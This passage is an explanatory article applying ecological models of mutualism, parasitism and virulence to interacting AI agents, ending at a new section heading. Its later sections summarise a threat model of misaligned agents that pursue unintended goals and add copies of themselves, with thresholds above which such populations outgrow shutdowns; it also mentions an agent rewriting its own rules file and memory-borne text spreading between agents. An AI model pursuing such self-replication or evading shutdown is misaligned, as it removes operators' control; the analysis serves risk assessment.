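# Co-evolution, symbiosis and parasitism among interacting AI systems

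## What are mutualism, parasitism and dependence between AI systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now interact with one another in some of their work. One program writes code and another checks it, a new system learns from text that an older one produced, and a program that runs a small shop reports to another that acts as its manager. AI researchers have begun to describe such relations with terms from biology. In mutualism, each side does better than it would without the other. In parasitism, one side gains from a lasting association and the other, the host, is harmed by it. An AI ecosystem is a set of AI systems that affect one another's performance, training or continued use, together with the infrastructure they share.

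### Models and agents

A model is a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the outputs score better on some measure, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. The prompt is the text a model receives when it runs. Operators, the people or companies that deploy a model, usually write part of the prompt in advance. This part, called the system prompt, gives the model standing instructions. Memory is stored text, such as notes or a record of earlier steps, that is added to later inputs.

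An agent is a model with a goal, tools and usually a memory, which acts over many steps without a person prompting it at each one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as four parts, $(\Phi, \mathcal{A}, M, \pi)$: the language model $\Phi$ that reasons, the tool calls $\mathcal{A}$ it can make, the memory $M$, and a decision rule $\pi$ that maps the history to the next action. Under this definition, two agents can share the same model. If Claude writes a program under one prompt and reviews it under another, there are two agents with one set of weights, and any mutualism, parasitism or dependence is between the agents.

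### Relations by sign

Ecologists sort relations by the sign of the effect on each side. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Effect on A | Effect on B | Name | Between AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| gain | gain | mutualism | A coding agent and a testing agent each finish more tasks together than alone |
| gain | loss | parasitism (B is the host) | An agent passes its own work to another, which then lacks the budget for its tasks |
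| gain | none | commensalism | A model learns from text that another model has already published |
| loss | loss | competition | Two agents keep overwriting each other's changes to one file |

The signs don't show how large the effects are or what happens next, so ecologists use growth equations for that. A pair can also move between rows. *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* treats mutualism, commensalism and parasitism as a continuum, where a pair's position can change as either partner develops or the surroundings change.

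People often confuse symbiosis, mutualism, parasitism and dependence, which describe different aspects of a relationship. Symbiosis is a close and lasting association between different kinds of organism or system, whether it helps or harms them. The botanists Albert Bernhard Frank and Anton de Bary, who brought the word into biology in the 1870s, used it for the whole range from parasitism to mutualism, as *A Developing Symbiosis* recounts. Many later writers use it only for mutualism. *A New Classification of Technologies* (2017), which applies the sign table to pairs of technologies, reserves "symbiosis" for long-run mutual benefit. The broad sense is more useful for AI systems, because someone can establish that two agents work closely together long before anyone knows who benefits.

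Mutualism means only that each system benefits the other, whereas co-evolution means that two systems change repeatedly, each in response to the other's last change. The strict definition in biology, which the biologist Jeremy Yoder summarises as specific, simultaneous, reciprocal adaptation by pairs of species, is hard to meet. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1980 that a good fit between two species does not prove they co-evolved. The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023) explains that the traits may have determined which species could interact in the first place. The same mistake is possible with AI systems. If a reviewing agent catches exactly the mistakes a certain coding agent makes, it may have changed in response to that agent, or an operator may have tried five reviewers and kept the one that fitted. Yoder finds the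 strict definition too narrow for the ways species shape one another, and would rather ask how a pair co-evolved than whether it did.

A system's dependence on a partner is obligate if the system cannot function or persist alone, and facultative if it can but does worse. Dependence can be one-sided. *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* gives the example of parasites that need hosts, while the hosts do better without them.

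### What counts as a benefit

Biologists usually define categories such as mutualism and parasitism by the partners' genetic fitness, roughly their success in leaving descendants, according to *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research*. There is no agreed equivalent for AI systems, and whether they meet the conditions for natural selection is a separate question. For an AI system, "benefit" can mean at least three things: more copies or longer use, a higher reward in training (the score that training pushes a model to raise), or better results on the operator's task.

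The same pair of systems can be mutualistic by one measure and parasitic by another. Suppose a vendor sells a coding agent and a reviewing agent as a package. Customers like the idea of checked code and run both far more than they would run either alone, so the relation is mutualistic when measured by use. The vendor also keeps training both agents, rewarding the coder for code that passes tests and the reviewer for each fault it reports. Training then favours reviewers that report faults in sound code. The coder rewrites working drafts in response, and some of the rewrites fail. The reviewer's reward goes up and the coder's goes down, so when measured by reward, the reviewer is a parasite and the coder is its host.

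Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides a milder real case. In this experiment, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Staff sometimes found that the two had exchanged messages all night, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". If benefit is measured by use, each agent benefited the other by adding hours of running time, but the shop gained nothing from these exchanges.

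It is harder to say whether the manager helped the shop during its working hours. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of the manager. The shop also got newer models, better tools and revised instructions in the same phase, so before-and-after figures cannot isolate the manager's effect.

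### The removal test

What would isolate it is a comparison of each side with and without the other, everything else held equal. Write $w_A(B)$ for how well A does with B, on a measure fixed beforehand, and $w_A(0)$ for how well A does without it. The effect of B on A is

$$\Delta_A = w_A(B) - w_A(0),$$

and $\Delta_B$ is the same with the letters exchanged. Two positive values mean mutualism; one positive and one negative mean parasitism, provided the association lasts.

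*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) comes close to running this test on coding agents. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem, and in some conditions a reviewer then saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. The models were OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The pass rates below come from the study. The last column is an illustration that uses invented token counts (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill). It assumes that the operator has a million tokens, a draft uses 10,000 and a review uses 2,000, so the budget covers 100 tasks without review and 83 with it.

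| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate | Tasks solved on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | 72 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 74 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 70 |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | 91 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 76 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 69 |

When Claude reviews its own drafts, the reviews only use up tokens. The pass rate does not change, and the operator ends up with 15 fewer solved tasks because those tokens went to reviews. Having Codex review Claude's drafts is worse because it uses tokens and also does damage. The study found that harmful reviews replaced working drafts with ones that failed.

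Even a helpful reviewer has to earn its keep. If a review costs a fraction $c$ of what a draft costs, it pays on a fixed budget only when

$$\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{1+c} > p_{\text{without}},$$

where $p$ is the pass rate. For Codex with Claude as reviewer the break-even point is a review costing about 25 per cent of the draft; for Codex reviewing itself it is about 18 per cent, which is why that row loses at the invented price of 20. The rule assumes that a failed task wastes only its tokens. Where faulty code does expensive damage, much dearer reviews are worth having.

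The test also applies to the reviewer. Claude alone passes 91.4 per cent of the tasks, and the pair in which it reviews Codex passes 89.7 per cent. On task results, then, Codex gains 18.1 points from the association and Claude gains nothing. If Claude benefits, it is by being used more, because an operator who would otherwise have run only Codex now pays for Claude too.

Comparing a system with and without its partner can overstate the partner's contribution if the lone system also has fewer resources. Codex gained 18.1 points when Claude reviewed its draft, but it gained 12.9 when it reviewed the draft itself, so only 5.2 points came from having Claude as the reviewer. A fair test gives the lone system the resources that its partner would have used. Kim and colleagues did this across 260 configurations, comparing one agent with several at matched computing budgets. On a financial analysis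 benchmark, teams under a coordinating agent scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent in relative terms. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, agents working separately scored 70 per cent lower, and every kind of team did worse than the single agent. The run records show that the teams did worse because they used their budget on messages about unnecessary subtasks. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the material and crafted the item, whereas a team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

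On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs and the benchmark closest to the coder and reviewer's work, every team did 2 to 15 per cent worse than a single agent. Those runs used only 20 tasks each and models from 2025, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But across the benchmarks, adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The Claude rows in the table fit that pattern, though Codex, which scored 71.6 per cent alone, still improved with review. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) likewise found single-agent designs more cost-efficient than multi-agent ones for automated code review.

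How often the partner works matters too. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a policy of reviewing every completed turn spends reviews on status updates and refusals, which contain nothing to fix. It also distinguishes the faults a reviewer reports from any improvement in the final software. A reviewer can report many faults without improving the software.

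Biologists have tested dependence for decades by removing one partner, and they know where this method misleads. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) gathered experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and their hosts that measured the host's fitness with and without the bacteria. Some bacteria are hard to remove because they live in host cells that antibiotics do not reach, and those are probably the partners their hosts need most. Others protect the host against enemies, so they look useless in a test with too few enemies. Both problems also arise with AI systems. Switching off a model whose outputs helped to train another does not remove its influence, which is already in the other's weights. The only clean comparison is to retrain the second model without those outputs. A reviewing agent that specialises in security holes will appear to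 waste money on any benchmark that has none.

### Depending on a harmful partner

A system can do much worse after its partner is removed even if the partner was doing it no good. This can happen in bacteria that carry plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that copy themselves separately from the cell's chromosome. Some plasmids carry genes for a long-lasting toxin and for an antidote that breaks down quickly, as *The concepts and origins of cell mortality* explains. While the plasmid is present, the cell keeps making antidote and survives. If the cell loses the plasmid, the antidote runs out first and the leftover toxin kills it. Yet cells that had never carried the plasmid would probably grow faster than those that do, according to *Evolution of temperate pathogens*.

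Biologists called this "addiction". In *Beyond plasmid addiction*, Mendoza-Guido and Rojas-Jimenez (2025) think the label is too narrow because such gene pairs also help mobile DNA exclude competitors. Their objection doesn't change the lesson for removal tests.

Suppose a coding agent solves 80 out of 100 tasks. Its operator then replaces the agent's own note-keeping with an outside memory service. The service is slow and sometimes returns the wrong notes, so the agent now solves 70. When the service goes down, the agent has no notes and solves 30. The agent is worse off with the service than it was before, because it solves 10 fewer tasks, but it also depends heavily on the service, because it solves 40 fewer during an outage.

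Harm and dependence therefore need different baselines. To assess benefit or harm, we compare the system with one that never had the partner or has had time to adjust to life without it. To assess dependence, we compare it with the same system just after the partner has gone. Fisher and colleagues measured dependence. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses the first baseline, defining mutualism as lasting only as long as humans are better off than they were before AI. A society that could no longer cope without AI would not meet that definition if it had been better off before.

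Dependence also varies between pairs made up of the same two kinds of partner. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, paired strains of the single-celled organism *Paramecium bursaria* with strains of the alga that lives inside it, and found relationships ranging from loose association to mutual dependence. Pairs of AI agents may be no more uniform, since exchanging the roles of Codex and Claude turns a gain of 18.1 points into a loss of 8.6.

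### Detecting a parasite from information flow

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, try to classify a relationship by observing it as it runs, rather than by switching one partner off. They study a simulated person and a simulated chatbot, not two AI systems. They model the person, the chatbot and the person's surroundings as three players in a game, each with two possible states. The person knows the task well or poorly, the chatbot is strong or weak, and the surroundings are complex or simple. The simulated person learns by trial and error which prompts give good results.

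The main tool is mutual information,

$$I(S;M) = \sum_{s,m} p(s,m)\,\log\frac{p(s,m)}{p(s)\,p(m)},$$

which measures how much the state of the person $S$ reveals about the state of the machine $M$. It is zero when the two are independent. A related quantity, transfer entropy, adds a direction: how much one side's past helps to predict the other's next state, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. In the run labelled "machine parasite", mutual information rose early and then fell, while transfer entropy showed the person strongly influencing the machine and the machine hardly influencing the person. Hu-Bolz and Stovold read this one-way flow as parasitic: the machine extracts what it needs in order to predict the person, then stops tracking them.

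There are two reasons to doubt that reading. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the machine's influence on the person close to zero for this run, so the lopsided information flow is largely an input to the simulation. Information flow also shows who learns from whom, not who is harmed, and a machine that learns from a person without harming them is a commensal rather than a parasite. The paper is motivated by the harm of relying on a chatbot until one can no longer manage without it, but the simulated person in the parasite run barely responds to the chatbot. Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model on real data. Two AI agents would be easier to study because their exchanges leave complete logs, but a removal test would still be needed to measure harm.

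### What can change, and how fast

A judgment that a relationship between AI systems is mutualism, parasitism or dependence applies to a particular time, because the systems can change. Memory changes fastest. In the scheme of Kim and colleagues, every action and its result are added to the agent's history, so the next decision has a different input. Stored instructions can change within minutes, whenever an operator or the agent itself edits a file. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, describes an agent whose identity file, which sets its rules and manner, changed 14 times in 30 days. The agent made 12 of the edits itself, and its weights never changed. Jeong offers this as an opening anecdote, so it illustrates what is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

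A system's weights change only when someone trains its model further or replaces it with another. Claudius ran on three successive Claude models over the two phases of Project Vend, the second of which Anthropic described six months after the first. The mix of systems also changed when the manager and a third agent, which designed merchandise, joined. The third agent did better than the manager, in Anthropic's view partly because its role was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's. A system can also lose a partner for reasons unrelated to their interaction. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues had to leave it out of two of their six benchmarks.

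The speed of a change can affect how easily someone can reverse it. Anthropic largely stopped the all-night conversations by rewriting prompts, without new training. If the models had been trained on each other's messages and the habit had entered their weights, a new prompt might have hidden it without removing it.

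## What do ecological equations predict about partners and parasites?

Ecologists use growth equations to work out whether the populations of two partner species will settle at a steady size, keep growing or die out together. Each equation combines the factors that enlarge a population with those that shrink it. Ecologists have studied such equations for mutualism for about 90 years, and AI researchers have recently begun to adapt them to populations of agents.

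### Two partners that help each other

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote equations for species that compete with or eat one another. In 1935 Georgy Gause and Alexander Witt changed the sign of the competition terms so that each species helped the other, as Hale and Valdovinos recount in *Ecological theory of mutualism* (2021), a review of the field. The result is

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1N_1\,\frac{K_1 - N_1 + a_{12}N_2}{K_1}, \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2N_2\,\frac{K_2 - N_2 + a_{21}N_1}{K_2}.$$

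Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of populations 1 and 2, and $dN_1/dt$ is the rate at which $N_1$ changes. The growth rate $r_1$ is how fast population 1 grows per member when it is small and alone. The carrying capacity $K_1$ is the size at which it levels off without its partner. The benefit coefficient $a_{12}$ is how many extra members of population 1 each member of population 2 makes room for.

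Suppose population 1 consists of coding agents and population 2 of reviewing agents, and we count the running copies of each. A population grows when operators start more copies than they stop. If $K_1 = 100$, operators would run 100 coding agents if there were no reviewing agents. If $a_{12} = 0.5$, every two reviewing agents make it worthwhile to run one more coding agent.

Population 1 stops changing when $N_1 = K_1 + a_{12}N_2$. If the two populations have the same $K$ and the same $a$, they settle at the same size $N$, so

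$$N = K + aN \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{K}{1-a}.$$

With $K = 100$ and $a = 0.5$, each population reaches 200, twice what it would reach alone. The first 100 members of each population make room for 50 more in the other, those 50 make room for 25 more in return, and so on, with each round half the size of the last.

When the populations differ, the steady size of the first is

$$N_1 = \frac{K_1 + a_{12}K_2}{1 - a_{12}a_{21}}.$$

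One extra coder makes room for $a_{21}$ reviewers, who make room for $a_{12}a_{21}$ further coders. If $a_{12}a_{21}$ is below 1, each round of additions is smaller than the last, and both populations level off. If it is 1 or above, the additions don't shrink, the formula no longer gives a positive size, and both populations grow without limit. In the symmetric case with $a = 1$, the equation reduces to $dN/dt = rN$, which is exponential growth.

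The ecologist Robert May called this unlimited growth a "silly solution". John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher, who worked out the possible outcomes in 1978, thought it was still somewhat informative, because it at least means that the pair does not die out. But the solution does not predict how large either population will be.

### Benefits that level off

The problem is that the coefficient $a$ is constant, so the thousandth partner helps as much as the first. *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* (2013) lists physical reasons why this doesn't happen in nature: an animal has one mouth, a cell has a limited area of membrane, and every item of food takes some minimum time to handle. A coding agent has similar limits. A second reviewer may find faults that the first missed, but the twentieth will mostly repeat what others have reported, and the agent has to read it all.

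In 1989 David Wright wrote a model in which the benefit levels off as partners become more numerous. Hale and Valdovinos give a general version of it:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = N_1\left(r + \frac{bN_2}{h + N_2} - sN_1\right).$$

The largest benefit that partners can provide is $b$, and $h$ is the number of partners that provides half of it. The crowding term $sN_1$ slows growth as population 1 gets larger. Because the benefit cannot exceed $b$, population 1 never settles above $(r+b)/s$, however many partners it has.

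If both populations have $r = 1$, $b = 3$, $h = 100$ and $s = 0.01$, each would settle at 100 without the other. If every partner helped as much as the first few, the benefit coefficient would be 3 and both populations would grow without limit. Because the benefit levels off, they settle at about 330 each, and no number of partners could raise either above 400.

The shape of the benefit curve matters little. *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism* (2025) lists models in which the benefit levels off as a fraction or as an exponential, and others in which partners relieve crowding. Hale and Valdovinos found the same broad pattern across saturating models, with stable coexistence at high numbers and, for partners that need each other, a threshold at low numbers. They also point out that many of these models keep the crowding term without explaining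 what causes the crowding. The term is essential here because, with $s = 0$ and a positive $r$, a population would still grow forever, with little help from its partner.

### Partners that cannot survive alone

An obligate mutualist has a negative $r$, so it shrinks when its partner is absent. This could happen to the coding agents if company rules forbade anyone to ship unreviewed code, and the reviewers would have no use without code to review. Change $r$ from 1 to $-0.5$ in the example and leave everything else alone. For equal populations, growth stops when

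$$-0.5 + \frac{3N}{100+N} - 0.01N = 0,$$

which has two solutions, $N = 50$ and $N = 100$. Two populations of 60 grow to 100 and stay there. Two populations of 40 provide too little help to offset their losses, and as they shrink they provide less, so both die out.

A large population can die out because its partner is scarce. Suppose there are 100 coders and 100 reviewers, and an outage removes 60 reviewers but no coders. The coders decline for a while, the reviewers recover, and both populations return to 100. If the outage removes 80 reviewers instead, the remaining 20 also multiply at first, but the coders decline too fast to support them, and both populations die out.

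These equations assume that no members enter a population from outside. An operator who notices the decline can start 50 reviewers in a minute, far faster than pollinators can reproduce. The threshold is therefore dangerous mainly where nobody monitors the population sizes, or where the operators who would have to restart one population don't need it themselves.

Partners that depend on each other are also sensitive to small changes in how much they help each other. If the largest benefit in the example falls from 3 to 2.9, the steady state at 100 vanishes and the populations die out from any starting size. *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions* (2013) notes that in Wright's model, a threshold with a stable state above it occurs only in a very small range of parameters. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports evidence of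 such sudden transitions both in models and in observations of several important ecosystems.

Without the levelling-off, obligate partners that help each other strongly also have a threshold, but above it they grow without limit, while those that help each other weakly always die out. The *Correction to Ecological theory of mutualism* (2024) fixes a figure caption in Hale and Valdovinos's original article that had swapped these two cases.

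Too many partners can also cause a collapse. In a model by Nathaniel Holland and Donald DeAngelis that Hale and Valdovinos discuss, one species consumes something the other supplies and provides a service in return. Above a certain ratio of consumers to suppliers, the consumers take more than their service makes up for, the suppliers decline, and both species go extinct. Reviewers that use up the coders' token budget could have the same effect. Increasing their number from, say, ten to a hundred could turn a mutualistic relation parasitic even if no individual reviewer changed.

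Ecologists disagree about whether mutualism makes a whole community fragile. Mathematical studies of large random networks of species have mostly found that it does. Stone (2020), in *The stability of mutualism*, argues that those studies almost always left out how abundant each species is. When he included abundance, mutualism raised populations and helped communities recover from disturbance. The threshold for a pair of obligate partners holds whichever side is right, but it does not imply that an AI ecosystem with many mutualisms must be unstable.

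### How harmful do parasites become?

For parasites, the usual measure of success is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$: the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects when no other host is infected yet. Above 1 the parasite spreads, and below 1 it dies out. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, write it as the rate of new infections multiplied by how long an infection lasts. In slightly simplified notation,

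$$R_0 = \frac{T S}{m + v}.$$

$T$ is the transmission rate and $S$ is the density of hosts available to infect. Virulence $v$ is the rate at which the parasite kills its hosts, and $m$ is the rate at which infections end for any other reason, such as recovery or death from another cause. The average infection lasts $1/(m+v)$.

If virulence had only this cost, parasites would evolve to be harmless. The trade-off hypothesis supposes that it also has a benefit. A parasite that copies itself faster inside the host passes to new hosts more easily, but it also kills the host sooner. If transmission rises with the square root of virulence, so that $T = c\sqrt{v}$ for some constant $c$, then

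$$R_0 = cS\,\frac{\sqrt{v}}{m+v}.$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $1/(2v) = 1/(m+v)$, which gives $v = m$. The most successful parasite therefore kills its hosts at the same rate that all other causes combined end infections. The table shows this calculation for rates per day, with $cS = 1$.

| Virulence $v$ | $R_0$ if other losses are 0.1 | $R_0$ if other losses are 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
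| 0.1 | **1.58** | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | **0.79** |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Short-lived hosts favour harsher parasites, because a parasite gives up little by killing a host that would soon have died anyway. But shorter host lives also make every parasite less successful. In the right-hand column of the table, no strain reaches 1, so all of them die out before any can evolve to be harsher.

Some parasites of AI agents might be text that persists in an agent's memory and gets copied to other agents. Wiping memories every two and a half days instead of every ten would move such a text from the left column to the right one and eliminate it. But if the agents exchanged messages three times as often, every number would triple, and the text would survive, with harsher variants doing better than milder ones. Frequent wiping is therefore safer when operators also limit contact between agents.

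The optimal virulence depends heavily on the assumption that transmission rises with the square root of virulence. If transmission instead rises as $v^k$, with $k$ below 1, the optimum is $km/(1-k)$, which is $m$ when $k = 0.5$ and $9m$ when $k = 0.9$. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that if transmission rises in direct proportion to virulence, there is no intermediate optimum, and the parasite evolves towards the highest virulence it can reach.

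### What biologists have found

The first evidence for the trade-off came from myxoma virus in rabbits. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* says biologists first described it as a trade-off between virulence and recovery, because more virulent strains killed more rabbits but the survivors took longer to clear the virus. Evidence that more virulent strains also transmit faster came later. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* cites studies that link virulence to transmission in malaria, HIV and a parasite of monarch butterflies. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports that strains that caused worse swelling around the eyes spread faster to uninfected animals.

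But many tests have failed to find the pattern. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common relation between virulence and transmission. Cressler and colleagues call clear demonstrations surprisingly uncommon. Few experiments measure the rates in the equations, and substitutes such as weight loss or anaemia may poorly reflect the rate at which hosts die. There is even less evidence for the shape of the curve, on which the optimum depends. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* found that models typically assume that transmission levels off, but few studies have tested this.

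The evidence for the prediction about short-lived hosts is also mixed. In several experiments, parasites became more virulent when biologists passed them through hosts that died early. Dieter Ebert and Katrina Mangin got the opposite result when they repeatedly replaced 80 per cent of a host population. The later explanation was that the high death rate left fewer hosts infected with several strains at once, which reduced the competition that had favoured virulent strains.

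Cressler and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the effect of the transmission route. A parasite that passes vertically, from a host to its offspring, depends more on the host surviving and reproducing than one that passes horizontally, between unrelated hosts. In experiments, parasites became milder when vertical transmission was increased and harsher when horizontal transmission was increased. One experiment used lambda, a virus that infects bacteria and can either burst its host and spread or stay in the host's genome and be inherited. A strain that mostly burst its hosts dominated early in the epidemic, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful, and a strain that mostly stayed in the genome took over later. A mathematical model had predicted the order and size of this change.

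Treatment can also change which parasites succeed. Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, has become more virulent since farmers began vaccinating against it. The vaccines keep birds alive without stopping infection or transmission, so strains that would have killed their hosts too quickly to spread now persist. The equivalent for AI agents would be a repair that kept a compromised agent working but didn't stop it from spreading the problem.

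For AI systems, then, the route of transmission is a better guide to how harmful something will be than the formula $v = m$. Selection should favor mildness in something that passes only from a model to its successors, but not in something that spreads between the agents of unrelated operators. Even this prediction assumes that there are several variants and that the more successful ones become more common.

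### Agents that help their own kind

Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, use population and ecosystem models from theoretical ecology to derive three risk indicators for assessing applications of AI. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use one such model to ask when a population of misaligned agents, which pursue goals their operators did not intend, could keep growing.

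Their model has a threshold like that of obligate mutualists, but it describes a single population whose members help one another. In 1932 the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee and Edith Bowen found such a benefit in goldfish, which survived longer in poisoned water in a group than alone. When cooperation matters so much that a small population shrinks while a large one grows, ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. The population size at which decline turns into growth is the Allee threshold.

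Crawley and Tanaka count a unit as one active AI system that can help to add further ones. A controller and its subagents count as a single unit if they act as one system, and a copy of a model's weights counts for nothing until it runs and can contribute. In each interval of length $\tau$, all $N$ units make one joint attempt to add more. It succeeds with probability $p(N)$ and then adds $\kappa$ units for every existing one. Meanwhile a fraction $\mu$ of the units is lost, for instance because operators shut them down or their budgets run out. On average,

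$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right].$$

The population grows when $p(N)$ exceeds the break-even probability $p_{\text{crit}} = \mu/\kappa$. If the agents worked separately, each with a fixed chance of success, the population would grow or shrink at the same rate per agent whether it had ten agents or ten thousand. A threshold in population size can therefore arise only if the chance of success depends on $N$.

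To get that dependence, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper resolves a fixed share of the attempts that would otherwise fail, but it multiplies the work by the number of branches at each step. Success therefore rises slowly with work. If $N$ units do $N$ times the work of one, the success curve is

$$p(N) = 1 - (1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta},$$

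where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate that testers measured with $N_{\text{ref}}$ units. The collaboration gain $\beta$ sets how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $p_{\text{crit}}$ gives the critical population. It is simplest to write with failure rates, $f_{\text{ref}} = 1 - p_{\text{ref}}$ for the tested group and $f_{\text{crit}} = 1 - p_{\text{crit}}$ at break-even:

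$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{f_{\text{ref}}}{f_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, break-even is 20 per cent and the collaboration gain is 0.035. With that gain, doubling the population removes only about 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures, so it takes nearly five doublings to get from 10 to 20 per cent:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = 16\left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035} = 16 \times 1.125^{28.57} \approx 463.$$

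A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population in decline, although 500 of the same agents would grow.

The figure of 463 is very sensitive to its inputs because $1/\beta$ is a large exponent. The next table holds the success rate for 16 agents at 10 per cent and varies the other two inputs. Crawley and Tanaka estimated gains between 0.025 and 0.069 from OpenAI's published results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a security benchmark.

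| Collaboration gain | Break-even 15% | Break-even 20% | Break-even 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 157 | 1,780 | 371,000 |
| 0.035 | 82 | 463 | 21,000 |
| 0.069 | 37 | 88 | 611 |

Each estimate of the gain is based on only three data points, with 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the benchmark did not test whether agents could add members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit the same points and give very different predictions for larger populations. Encouragingly, the table suggests that shutting agents down somewhat faster could make a large difference. With a gain of 0.035, increasing the loss rate by half raises break-even from 20 to 30 per cent and the threshold from 463 to 21,000.

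### Testing the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the fraction of agents lost in each interval stays the same as the population grows, but a large population may be easier to notice and so lose a larger fraction. This could matter a great deal because success rises slowly with population size, from 20 per cent at 463 agents to only 28 per cent at 10,000. If the loss rate increased by a little over 40 per cent across the same range, a population of 10,000 would stop growing. Larger populations might instead evade defenders better, which would make the threshold lower than the formula gives.

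The equation also assumes unlimited resources. Growth speeds up as the success rate approaches 100 per cent, but with the example's numbers the rate reaches 50 per cent only at about 310 million agents, and computing power would be scarce long before that. Growth is slow just above the threshold. If a success adds one unit for every two existing ones ($\kappa = 0.5$) and a tenth of the units disappear in each interval ($\mu = 0.1$), a population of 10,000 grows by about 4 per cent per interval.

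The assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the population matters just as much. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a success that lets every agent add others in parallel. If each success instead added at most 50 agents, however large the population, and a tenth of the agents disappeared in each interval, losses would on average equal the largest possible gain once there were 500 agents. The population could not keep growing beyond that size.

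They examine the assumption of pooled work most closely. If useful work grows more slowly than the population, as $N^{0.72}$, the threshold rises from 463 to 1,714. If a shared channel or evaluator becomes a bottleneck, work levels off, and the threshold in their example is about 550. With the same bottleneck but a collaboration gain below about 0.026, there is no threshold and populations of every size decline. If crowding makes large groups less productive than medium-sized ones, the population grows only between 761 and 2,610 agents, so any population that starts above 761 moves towards 2,610.

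The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents often wasted their budget on messages about unnecessary subtasks, but Crawley and Tanaka cite a study of software reproduction tasks in which success rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Those were different tasks, and a team that reproduces software well may be no better at adding members.

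The equation also follows the average population, which can mislead when all the agents share one attempt. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, a successful attempt multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failed one by 0.9. At 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds. Over five intervals the typical result is $1.4 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.92$, a decline of 8 per cent, but the average over many such populations stays level because a few lucky ones grow much larger. The typical population would grow only if the success rate exceeded about 24 per cent, which takes about 1,900 agents.

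Crawley and Tanaka say that they have not shown any current population to be near a threshold, and that their model is not meant to make exact predictions. They recommend that laboratories deploy larger populations gradually and in controlled conditions, measure how success changes with size, and repeat these measurements for every new generation of models. The uncertainty in their numbers strengthens the case for doing so. If a plausible range of gains puts the threshold anywhere from 88 to 1,780 agents, a test on 16 gives little assurance about 1,000, and a laboratory would need to test closer to the size it means to deploy.

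The model also leaves out agents that join from outside. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* includes this process. It divides AI labour into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool, and developing cooperative systems sometimes produces uncooperative ones. Its other rates describe how effectively each pool propagates itself, how much misbehaviour people detect, and how fast they correct it. Adding a steady inflow to Crawley and Tanaka's equation changes its prediction for small populations. Without inflow, a population below 463 dies out. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$ as before, the average net loss below the threshold is never more than about 2.4 agents per interval, so an inflow of three per interval would raise the average population above 463 even from zero.

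## What happened when self-copying programs evolved together?

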